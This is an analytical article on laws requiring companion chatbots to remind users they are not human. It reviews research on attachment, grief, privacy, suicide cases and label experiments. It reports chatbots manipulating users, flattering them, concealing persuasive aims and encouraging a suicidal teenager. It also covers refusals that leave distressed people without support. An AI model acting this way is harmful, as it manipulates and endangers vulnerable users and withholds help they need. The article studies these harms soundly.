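Users can easily assume that because a chatbot won't gossip, nobody else can read their conversation. Gratch and colleagues quote a 1996 explanation of why people are honest with computers, which refers to "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that answers "disappear" into the machine. But companion chats don't disappear, and users in Nguyen and colleagues' study were able to hand over tens of thousands of messages, some about suicidal thoughts and abuse. They shared these voluntarily, but a hacker could take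 such messages without consent. Yet the people in Shi and colleagues' studies who preferred to confide in AI expected it to be more confidential than a human stranger.

A reminder that says only "you are not talking to a human" could reinforce this mistake. A user may take it to mean that no person will ever see the conversation, when it means only that no person is writing the replies. New York lets operators choose their own wording, so they could add that the company stores the chat and that it lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a therapist. This would be news to many users, unlike the fact that the chatbot is not human.

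A notice that employees or a court might one day read the chat would probably make some people confide less. Participants in the 2014 experiment who thought a person was listening were more afraid of being judged, and the notice raises a similar fear. The effect may be weaker than in the experiment, though, because a possible future reader is less inhibiting than a present listener. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people seal their written answers in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than they do face to face, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later. In Shi and colleagues' studies, beliefs about confidentiality were also a weaker predictor of whether people chose a human or a chatbot than beliefs about support and judgment were.

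Confiding can help people, so less of it is not always better. In Ho, Hancock and Miner's experiment, people felt better and more optimistic after talking about their feelings than after describing their schedule. Someone with no other confidant might respond to a privacy warning by telling nobody. This matters most when the secret is about suicide, because a crisis protocol can direct users to help only if they reveal that they need it. In a 1973 study that Gratch and colleagues cite, people gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in a traditional assessment.

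A privacy notice is more useful at the start of a chat, when people can still decide what to put on record. If it first appears after three hours, the man who has been drinking may already have named his employer, his doctor and the friend who drove him home.

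## Could reminders cause distress or suicidal thoughts?

The commentary warns that reminders might sadden lonely people and, in extreme cases, lead someone towards suicide. Several studies are relevant to the first warning, although none tested a reminder. The second warning is based on a chain of reasoning and a few deaths.

### The bittersweet paradox

The idea of a "bittersweet paradox" comes from a study of r/Replika, the forum Laestadius and her colleagues had also used. The study is one of 14 reviewed in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026). It covered six years of the forum, up to March 2023. Software extracted the text from about 35,600 screenshots of Replika conversations and sorted the screenshots by topic. A second program labelled the post that came with each screenshot as mainly joyful, loving, surprised, angry, fearful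 or sad.

More than a third of the conversations were intimate, meaning they involved affection, imagined hugs and kisses, or sex. Users who shared more of these conversations wrote more loving posts, but also more sad ones. The researchers suggest that people seek closeness from AI when they are lonely, and are saddened by how shallow and inauthentic that closeness is. One user told their Replika that they missed it, but that it was not real.

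The link with sadness is weak. By the study's estimates, going from sharing no intimate conversations to sharing only those raises the proportion of a user's posts that are sad by less than three percentage points, compared with about 12 points for technical failures and scripted replies. The software could detect only that a post was sad, so the researchers had to interpret why. Some of these users may have been sad before they opened the app.

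The study also found that users who shared more everyday chat, such as talk about hobbies or plans for the day, wrote fewer sad posts. This fits the authors' expectation that a reminder would do less harm during a lighter exchange. Users who confided more wrote more fearful posts, often because Replika had seemed conscious. One Replika unsettled its user by saying it hoped to become a machine beautiful enough for a soul to live in. A reminder that they were talking to an AI might have reassured that user.

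*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22,374 discussions on a Character.AI forum, includes a clearer example of the paradox. A user's chatbot said it loved them and would find them in the real world. The user found this upsetting "because I know it's not real", and wished it were. A reminder might have renewed that pain, but the chatbot's promise caused it by making the user want something they knew was impossible.

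About 1% of the discussions concerned chatbots modelled on a person or pet who had died. One user had recreated his late girlfriend. He knew the chatbot was not her and took comfort in pretending she was still there. A reminder in the middle of that conversation would interrupt the pretence without correcting any mistake, and it could hurt him. But another forum member warned that the chatbot's personality could displace his memory of the real woman.

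### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Distress is much more visible when users lose a companion. Jaime Banks, who also worked on the "Jackie" experiment, surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down. According to Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, these users had spent an average of 16.8 hours a week on the app and described the loss as a death or even a murder. Banks told Scientific American that the users understood the chatbot was not a real person, but that their feelings about the connection were real.

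These users' grief supports the commentary's claim that people who know what a chatbot is can still be badly hurt. But the users were mourning a lost companion, so their grief is weak evidence of how they would be affected by reminders that it was not human, which they had already accepted.

Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and his colleagues measured how users reacted to two major chatbot updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which some users experienced as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than GPT-4o. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

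| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The updates almost certainly caused much of the increase, since the posts turned negative within weeks. Some of it could reflect who was posting, because angry users are more likely than contented ones to write about an unpopular change. The mental health figures count words such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", not diagnoses. De Freitas noted that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and he expects the average person to react less strongly.

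In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the protest against the loss of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, Lai analysed 1,482 posts and found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. Everyone in the sample had joined the protest, so we can't tell from it how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

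Measures meant to protect people can cause this kind of distress too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s "much-needed", but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell".

Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found reports of crying, insomnia, anxiety and depressive symptoms after companions changed or disappeared. They did not calculate a combined effect size, and the studies were too varied for one to mean much. The accounts of intense distress came largely from users' online posts and interviews rather than clinical assessments. The reviewers conclude that disruption and distress are associated, but that the evidence cannot establish that one causes the other.

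### Is a notice anything like a loss?

Suppose a woman talks every evening to a companion chatbot she calls Daniel. One night, an update makes it cold and forgetful. Another night, she tells it how low she feels, and it responds with a scripted refusal instead of its usual warmth. On a third night, the app displays a reminder that she is talking to an AI, and Daniel's next message is as affectionate as the last.

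The reminder laws require only the on-screen notice. It may spoil her mood or her absorption in the conversation, but she can carry on talking to the companion she knows and still get his help. The update takes that companion away, and the refusal withdraws his help when she has just asked for it.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied chatbot refusals directly, by surveying 32 users and 21 mental health professionals and then interviewing six users and ten professionals. One user became angry and sad when ChatGPT would not continue a conversation, and described feeling "like I was losing a friend". Another felt betrayed, despite knowing that this was a machine following safety protocols. One professional worried that a person who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that scripted disclaimers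 can also feel like rejection and leave severely distressed people without support.

A poorly designed reminder could have some of the same effect. If Daniel himself announced in a flat voice that he was not human, the woman might well feel that he had withdrawn from her. One interviewee preferred refusals that were obviously system messages, because refusals blended into the chatbot's replies corrupted the voice she relied on. By the same logic, a notice clearly separate from the conversation should disturb it less than one the companion delivers. But another interviewee found obvious system messages "corporate", so a separate notice will not suit everybody.

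One suggestion from the interviews is also surprising in light of the commentary. When asked how a chatbot could refuse more kindly, one user suggested that it say it was "an AI, not human", and so could make mistakes that might hurt them. The laws require operators to disclose that same fact, and this user saw it as a gentler way of saying no. It explained the chatbot's limits and expressed concern for the person reading it. Participants also wanted chatbots to explain what they can and cannot do before people come to rely on them, which supports having a good notice at the start.

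Survey participants rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49 on average). Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, so most of these ratings are guesses. The difference still illustrates that a message can upset someone without doing lasting harm. The same moment of sadness at 10 p.m. might end with someone going to bed, ringing a friend or brooding until morning.

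Thinking of a companion as software can even bring relief. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that some users coped with a loss by reminding themselves that the system was artificial. Similarly, the Replika user was glad to learn that their companion had turned cold because of an update, not because it disliked them. But these people turned to the thought when they needed it, while a timed notice appears whether or not the user wants it.

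Reminders therefore seem likely to make some isolated people sadder, at least briefly, but the evidence does not show how many or by how much. The effect is probably far smaller than the reaction to Replika's update, and estimates based on studies of grief would exaggerate the risk.

### Could a reminder suggest "joining" the chatbot?

(People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any time.)

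In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo explains how reminders could lead to suicidal thoughts. Telling isolated people that their only companion is not human implies that they cannot reach it in this reality. If they still think of it as existing somewhere, they might want to leave this reality to join it.

The last step requires the user to already believe that the chatbot has a reality of its own and that dying could be a way into it. A reminder that the chatbot is not human does not imply either belief. It could bring such beliefs to mind or make them feel more urgent, but it could also weaken them. A notice that described the chatbot as a computer program with nobody behind it would at least contradict the idea that there is someone to join, but, like the harsher wording in New York's bill A6767, it might hurt more.

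In UW-Milwaukee's release, Campos-Castillo describes a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot, but does not name them. The description fits Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024 at age 14, although neither author has publicly confirmed that they mean him. Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) reproduces his last exchange with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He promised to "come home" to it, and it urged him to do so.

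If "home" meant the chatbot's world, this is evidence that a vulnerable teenager can form the wish Campos-Castillo describes, but not that a reminder can cause it. The quoted exchange contains no reminder, and the chatbot stayed in character as it encouraged him. A message that broke the fiction at that point and directed him to help, as a crisis protocol should, seems more likely to have protected him than to have harmed him.

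The other case she raises concerns the phrase "I will shift". The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, in November 2023. Peralta had confided in Hero, another Character.AI chatbot, for less than three months. According to her parents' lawsuit, she and Setzer had both written the phrase repeatedly in their notebooks. A police report quoted in the lawsuit says the phrase appeared to refer to moving one's consciousness from the current reality to a desired one. The lawsuit also says that Peralta had discussed this idea with Hero.

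Campos-Castillo told Higley that the "shifting" community is active on TikTok and Reddit, and that its Reddit forum describes chatbots as a tool for shifting.

These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The Washington Post read 300 pages of Juliana's conversations and saw first-hand that she told Hero she was thinking of suicide. The meaning given to "I will shift" is the police's interpretation. Juliana's parents allege that Character.AI contributed to her death, and Setzer's mother has made a similar allegation about his. The Post's September 2025 article reported no court finding on the cause of either death, and Setzer's case was still open at the time.

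Campos-Castillo also says it is unclear whether an interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use, or whether stress and poor mental health led to both. She concludes only that the overlap calls for caution in designing reminders. Even if shifting did contribute to these deaths, that would not show that reminders did. Both teenagers died before November 2025, when New York's rule became the first to require periodic reminders, so no reminder required by these laws could have contributed.

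According to the complaint in a third family's lawsuit, a 14-year-old in New York attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to Character.AI. She had written beforehand that its chatbots gave her "an escape into another world". If the complaint is accurate, some young users do think of a chatbot's world as a place to go. But she attempted suicide after losing access to the chatbots, which again is a much greater disruption than seeing a reminder.

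Hero had suggested that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt, but nobody knew what she was telling Hero. After Juliana's death, her mother, Cynthia Montoya, said that telling Hero was "no different than her saying it to a wall". Learning that no person has seen the messages could matter a great deal to a user in that position, provided that the same notice offers a way to reach someone. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the newspaper that the right support at a critical moment can help someone survive. A statement that the chatbot is not human doesn't provide that support on its own.

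### Why a rare harm is hard to rule out

The claim about suicide is a hypothesis drawn from a few cases, and no publicly known case shows a reminder triggering suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rules are new, many users never chat long enough to see a periodic reminder, and operators do not publish records that would show what happened after reminders appeared.

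An ordinary trial could not settle the question. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide each year, and that reminders raise this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 32 million people for a year, half with reminders and half without. Character.AI had about 20 million users in 2025. An ethics board would also have good reason to object to a trial in which researchers waited for users to die.

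Individual cases won't show whether reminders cause distress or suicidal thoughts either. People in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, and anyone in New York who talks for three hours should receive a reminder. Even if reminders are harmless, someone will probably die shortly after seeing one eventually. The timing alone would not show that the reminder made any difference, though the person's family and the press would understandably suspect that it did.

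Researchers could learn more by measuring outcomes that are more common than suicide, such as hopelessness or suicidal thoughts in the hour after a reminder. These are imperfect substitutes, since most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. But a reminder would be much less worrying if it left isolated users no more hopeless than a neutral interruption did, and a clear increase in hopelessness would be a reason to change the reminder before anyone died.

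A tiny risk could still matter because so many people use chatbots. If all 20 million Character.AI users saw reminders and one in a million attempted suicide as a result, that would be 20 people. A tiny benefit could matter for the same reason. If reminders prevented one user in a million from attempting suicide, perhaps by interrupting a delusion or a conversation like Setzer's last one, removing them would leave 20 people without that protection. Nobody yet knows which effect is more common, or whether reminders have either one.

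## What have experiments with labels and warnings found?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave users of companion chatbots periodic reminders and measured their attachment, mood or use. Such an experiment would be feasible. Guingrich and Graziano had people chat with Replika for three weeks, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a four-week trial, measured how attached people became to chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship. Either study could have tested the laws by showing reminders to a random half of its participants.

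The existing evidence is indirect, coming from experiments in which people saw an AI label or a warning, usually during a single chat with a chatbot they had never used before. These experiments test whether telling people a fact they already know changes anything, and whether people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. They can't show what a reminder does to an isolated person months into a relationship with a chatbot.

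### "This chatbot is AI, not human"

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, came closest to testing the message that the laws require. They recruited people who had been in an ambiguous dispute, such as one about leaving somebody out or meddling in somebody's business, and asked them to discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

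The researchers randomly assigned the 2,610 participants to four groups. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout. One of these groups read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the last read this warning plus a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

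The "not human" banner made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. People who saw it trusted the chatbot as much as people who saw no label, thought it as objective, were as likely to want to use it again, and felt as understood, validated and cared for. The differences in how the two groups saw the chatbot were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, and the researchers had recruited enough people to detect a difference as small as 0.15.

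This result supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubt that reminders work, since the banner did not make people feel less cared for or less inclined to return. But it also counts against their warning of harm. If reading "not human" had made the chatbot's sympathy feel hollow, people should have felt less cared for. The researchers did not ask about sadness, though, so some participants could have found the chatbot as caring as ever and still felt sadder because it wasn't a person.

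The participants had also known this chatbot for only minutes, so they had no bond for the banner to weaken and little to grieve for. They were paid volunteers with a dispute to discuss, and were not selected for being lonely. The banner was there from the start, so it never interrupted anyone. In that respect it is more like the permanent disclaimer that Hawaii allows than New York's reminder, which can appear just after someone has described a very painful experience.

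### Telling people something they don't know

A message might do more if it told people something they didn't already know. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this idea in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the experiment in which 98% of people who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before a European Union rule began requiring providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI.

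The 1,500 participants, all adults in the UK, first rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to tell them it was trying to do so. Afterwards, participants rated the policy again.

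Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the disclosure varied. The control group saw no disclosure. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with an official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner above and below the chat repeated the message. The third group saw the same badge and statement, but also learned which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim. They could also read the instructions.

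| What the group learned | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 509 | 12.6 points |
| That it was an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI with instructions to persuade them | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect on persuasion. After adjusting for people's initial views, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it. People did notice the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it.

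The most likely explanation is that the label told participants nothing new. In the control group, which saw no AI label, 30% remembered seeing one. The chatbot's instructions, however, had been hidden, and revealing them cut its influence roughly in half. People who read the instructions silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They did not become significantly angrier or leave the chat sooner.

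For companion chatbots, this suggests that operators should tell users things they can't work out for themselves. Someone who talks to Replika every night knows that it is software, but may not know whether the operator has instructed it to sound hurt when they say goodbye. If the operator has, disclosing that instruction would probably have more effect than a reminder that the chatbot is not human.

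How much more is hard to say. The participants had only just met the chatbot, and on average they rated the importance of the policy at 43 out of 100, so they could easily discount what it told them. Somebody who loves a companion chatbot has a strong motive to make excuses for it. The experiment also measured opinions about a policy rather than attachment to a chatbot. A more informative notice may also hurt companion users more, because learning that a companion's tears follow an instruction could be devastating, while learning that a campaign wants your support is only mildly irritating. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. They also can't tell which part of it mattered, because everyone in the third group saw all of it.

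The stronger labels in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were less successful. Like the disclosure of intent, they described how the chatbot behaved, and they changed what people thought of it. People who read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted its morals less (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were less inclined to use it again (by 0.15). Adding the statement about harm didn't make these effects larger. But people in both groups were about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results are compatible with a modest effect on how right people felt, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but not with a large one.

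People who had read a label warning that the chatbot would flatter them also felt no less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change people's considered judgments of a chatbot, while sycophancy may work through their feelings. They cite research finding that flattery from other humans influences people even when they recognise that it is insincere.

Disclosure halved the chatbot's influence in the British experiment but hardly reduced it in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the British warning was more specific. The British participants read that this chatbot was trying to talk them into one particular position, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants read only that theirs "may" agree with them. People can easily assume that a general warning applies to somebody else. They may also be more willing to give up a new opinion about tax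 than the belief that they treated a friend fairly. Attachment to a companion chatbot is probably more like the belief about the friend, in which case Ibrahim and colleagues' result is the better guide to how reminders would affect it.

Whether people want to return is still relevant to dependence, and it is one of the few outcomes in these experiments close to what lawmakers want to change. However, participants only estimated how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and nobody checked whether they did. A person with no one else to talk to would also find it much harder to stay away.

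### The same words from a person or a machine

Another group of experiments is more worrying for anyone who designs reminders. In these, people receive a sympathetic reply, and the researchers vary who they say wrote it.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its label. Participants received a reply written by either a person or an AI, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which had written it. Wakslak explains in Labroots (2024) that people felt more heard when an AI had actually written the message, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it.

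The AI label appears to have roughly cancelled the advantage of the AI's better replies. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by the human, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Wakslak warned that these effects might change, and people in 2024 had much less experience of chatbots than they do now.

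The effect of the label has nevertheless held up in later work. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers told participants that some came from a human and others from an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They felt less positive about a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it (Workplace Insight, *People put a value on human connection*). People apparently care whether somebody spent time and effort on them, which they can't judge from the words alone.

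The effect is modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than advice labelled as AI. Advice labelled as written by a human with AI help scored no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. A label also doesn't always remove the AI's advantage. The 556 participants in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which were which. But they were judging replies to other people, not to themselves.

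Taken at face value, these results can support either side of the debate about reminders. Lonely people return to companion chatbots because they feel heard, which is also the benefit they get from them. A label that makes people feel less heard may weaken their attachment, as lawmakers hope, but only by taking away some of the comfort. If a man talks to a companion every evening and ignores his sister's calls, a reminder that makes the companion a little less satisfying might lead him to answer. A housebound woman with no one else to talk to would lose the same comfort and have nothing to replace it. None of these experiments tracked what people did after seeing a reminder, so they can't show whether it helped or harmed them.

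A reminder would probably have a smaller effect than these labels, though. Without the AI label, participants in Yin and Rubin's studies could believe that a person had written to them. Companion users don't believe that to begin with, so the relevant comparison for them is between the same AI with and without a label. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this and found that people felt just as cared for either way. The two sets of results would both make sense if a label changes how people feel only when it changes what they believe.

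This would also explain why people felt slightly less close to "Jackie" after reading that it had no mind or emotions, since the description may have changed what some of them believed. For users who still half-believe that their companion misses them, a message about feelings could therefore have effects, both good and bad, more like those Rubin and colleagues found.

The participants also had more alternatives to a chatbot than isolated users do. People tend to choose human empathy even though they rate AI's more highly, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In Rubin and colleagues' research, people were prepared to wait days or even weeks for a human to reply rather than hear from a chatbot immediately, but that is only an option for someone who has a person to wait for. A participant who feels a little less heard by one labelled reply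 is not much affected, whereas a user who has confided in the same companion for months might feel that those conversations had lost some of their value. Or the user may have accepted long ago that the companion isn't human, and no longer be affected by a reminder. A rating of a single message can't show which is more likely.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

The laws combine a notice at the start of a chat with reminders that interrupt it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly these two approaches, although its warnings were about manipulation, not whether the chatbot was human.

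Researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on social media, both with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o. At ten points, each just before a decision, the researchers had the chatbot try to steer people with a trick, such as flattering them, slipping in a topic they hadn't raised or claiming to remember the smell of bread. For example, the chatbot warmly described one hotel as a boutique gem and gave a cheaper hotel with better reviews a single flat sentence. The researchers counted how often people went along with the chatbot.

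The experiment had five groups of 30 people. One group had no help. Two read a briefing on the tricks beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI model detected a trick, the dog barked and asked a question about what the chatbot had just written. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

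| Help | How often people followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory written answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, while 13% of those who got this warning did.

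The briefings may have helped too, even though their effect was not statistically significant. They reduced compliance by about 12 percentage points, and with so few people in each group, a real effect of that size could miss significance. The dismissable warning did not differ significantly from the briefings either. No group saw the dog bark for no reason, so some of the warnings' benefit may have come from the interruption itself. The model that triggered the barking gave each person an average of about four alerts at points where the researchers had planned no trick.

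If timing does matter, that would be little reason to use periodic reminders. The dog barked in response to something the chatbot had just done, but a periodic reminder appears because three hours have passed. It also interrupts people, but without what probably makes a timely warning useful. At 9:15 p.m., for example, a chatbot might try to make a user feel guilty for leaving, and the reminder would appear at 10.

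Four out of five participants never flagged a trick, although they could have done so by clicking on an icon. The group that resisted best was no more aware of the manipulation afterwards than the others. People can evidently act differently after a warning without being able to report that anything has changed, so studies of reminders should record what users do after a reminder as well as how attached they say they feel.

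Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human experiences more often than any other trick, yet they accepted the suggestions that came with those claims 73% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, but it fits the pattern seen in Replika users.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who used it rated the chatbot's advice lower than a control group did. Both groups then learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive in a debriefing, but a gap of 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations remained, so hearing about the manipulation afterwards did not have the same effect as seeing it flagged at the time.

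In both experiments, the chatbot worked against the participants, so the right response was to trust its advice less. The trip to Paris in *AI Watchdog* was hypothetical, and the whole study took 30 to 40 minutes. The best response for an isolated person is less clear. They might be better off relying on their companion chatbot less, but they aren't just choosing between two hotels, and the chatbot may not be trying to trick them.

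### Warnings people have seen before

Participants in most of these experiments were seeing the label or warning for the first time. Someone who uses a companion chatbot might see the same notice for years. A person in New York who chats for more than three hours every evening would see one notice at the start and one reminder later, or about 60 notices a month. A 16-year-old in Washington who chats from seven until midnight every evening would see at least 150 a month.

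People stop noticing messages like these. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise research on computer security in which people respond less and less to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. This also happens with pop-up windows that interrupt a task. Fixed banners are prone to banner blindness, in which people overlook something in plain sight because it looks like something they usually ignore. Hawaii's permanent disclaimer seems particularly vulnerable to this.

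Changing the appearance of a warning can slow the decline. This may have helped the dog's warnings in *AI Watchdog*, each of which contained a new question about the current conversation. By the researchers' error counts, people who could dismiss the warnings saw about 13 of them over the two tasks, and the warnings still worked. Operators in New York choose the wording of their reminders, so they could rotate several versions, but an operator that only wants to comply has no reason to do so.

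The timing of a warning also affects whether people ignore it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people were more likely to disregard a message that interrupted a task, because they were trying to do two things at once. They disregarded the same message far less at a quieter moment. This supports the commentary's call for research on timing. Its authors worry that a badly timed reminder will hurt people, but they don't emphasise that it may also be the one people are least likely to take in.

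A more forceful approach is to make a warning impossible to ignore. In one security experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But people who see a security warning generally want to avoid the danger, and the interruption takes only a few seconds. Having to dismiss a full-screen notice is a greater burden for someone who has just told a companion chatbot about a miscarriage and is waiting to read its reply. In *AI Watchdog*, requiring a written answer also showed no sign of working better than a warning people could dismiss.

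As people get used to a reminder, its harms should weaken along with its benefits, since a notice that nobody reads can't make anyone sad. If so, the commentary's warning applies most strongly to the first few reminders a person sees, and after a month the notice might have little effect. But people may not get used to a painful message as they do to a dull one. Someone who ignores the reminder on 29 evenings could still read it on the thirtieth, when they are at their lowest. A one-evening trial would miss both possibilities, so researchers would need to show people the reminder for weeks and measure their reactions each time.

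## How else could users be protected?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on better timing and wording for reminders. Operators could change both now, within limits that differ by state. Lawmakers have also begun to restrict what chatbots do, which may protect users who are attached to them better than repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human.

### When should a reminder appear?

Reminders on a timer appear regardless of what is happening in the conversation. An operator could instead have software wait for a quiet moment, such as a change of subject, or hold a reminder back while a user is in crisis. The second option requires software that can detect distress, but operators need much of that ability anyway, because all twelve state laws require them to detect talk of suicide or self-harm.

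New York's rule, as the New York State Senate publishes it, doesn't allow the delay, but an operator can send the notice early and combine it with a crisis referral. Suppose a reminder is due at 10 p.m., and at 9:50 the user writes that they no longer want to live. New York requires a crisis referral at that point. The operator could send one message saying that the user is talking to an AI and can reach a person by calling or texting 988. This would arguably satisfy both rules and restart the three hours, so no second notice would appear at 10. The user would still get the reminder that the commentary warns could be harmful, but it would come with a way to reach a person.

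Oregon's three-hour reminder for minors has no exception for distress either, but California's rule is about to become more flexible. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces the three-hour reminder with a notice that operators must give minors and that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", according to the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026). With no fixed interval, an operator could wait until a distressed teenager was calmer before repeating the notice.

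Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most of its new duties, including this notice, start on July 1. The repeal appears to have no such delay, so California may require no periodic reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes a disclaimer that stays visible throughout the chat, in type at least as large as the largest text on the screen. Like Hawaii's permanent disclaimer, it can't interrupt anyone, but an operator can't pause it at a bad moment. Unlike other states' rules, the draft specifies that an interaction is continuous "regardless of temporary pauses in activity", even if the user switches to another character. The Colorado Attorney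 General's Office (2026) has invited comments on the draft, so these details may change.

### Who should deliver it?

A reminder can come from the interface, as a banner or pop-up, or from the chatbot in character. The interface is probably safer for most people, because a companion that interrupts a conversation to say it is software may seem to have withdrawn from the user.

New York accepts spoken or written notices and doesn't specify whose voice an operator must use. Colorado's draft requires a written disclaimer to be distinct from the conversation. For products without a screen, it would require operators to play minors a recorded disclaimer louder than the chat. A 15-year-old in bed, talking quietly to a companion chatbot, would probably notice the recording but would be unlikely to find it gentle.

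### Four things a reminder could say

| Message | Purpose | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not a human | Correct deception and interrupt growing attachment | Most users already know, and some may be saddened | A banner with this message had no detectable effect during a single chat |
| It has no feelings | Relieve guilt and correct the belief that the chatbot cares or waits | It may take away comfort, and some users won't believe it | 46 people felt slightly less close to a companion described as mindless than to one described as having a mind |
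| Take a break | Interrupt a long session | Users can dismiss it, and some have nobody else to turn to | Indirect: people who chat longer tend to fare worse, which doesn't show that a prompt helps |
| This chat is not confidential | Help users decide what to reveal | Someone with no other confidant may tell nobody | Indirect: people feared judgment more when they thought a person was listening |

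In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, gave the clearest defence of the first message. He accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but said that they start to treat it like a human anyway, and that the reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. The commentary's point that users already know therefore doesn't count against his argument. His argument depends on whether the interruption works, which the experiment with the "not human" banner didn't test.

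A message about feelings could help a user who feels guilty about leaving a companion chatbot alone, but could hurt one who has just been bereaved. An operator that can tell these users apart could word the message to suit each of them.

A reminder to "take a break" avoids most of the risks described in the commentary because it makes no claim about what the companion is. But it is odd advice for a person whose only confidant is the chatbot, unless it also suggests something to do. A message such as "You mentioned your sister earlier. Would you like to call her?" would be more useful, although the operator would have to use what the person confided.

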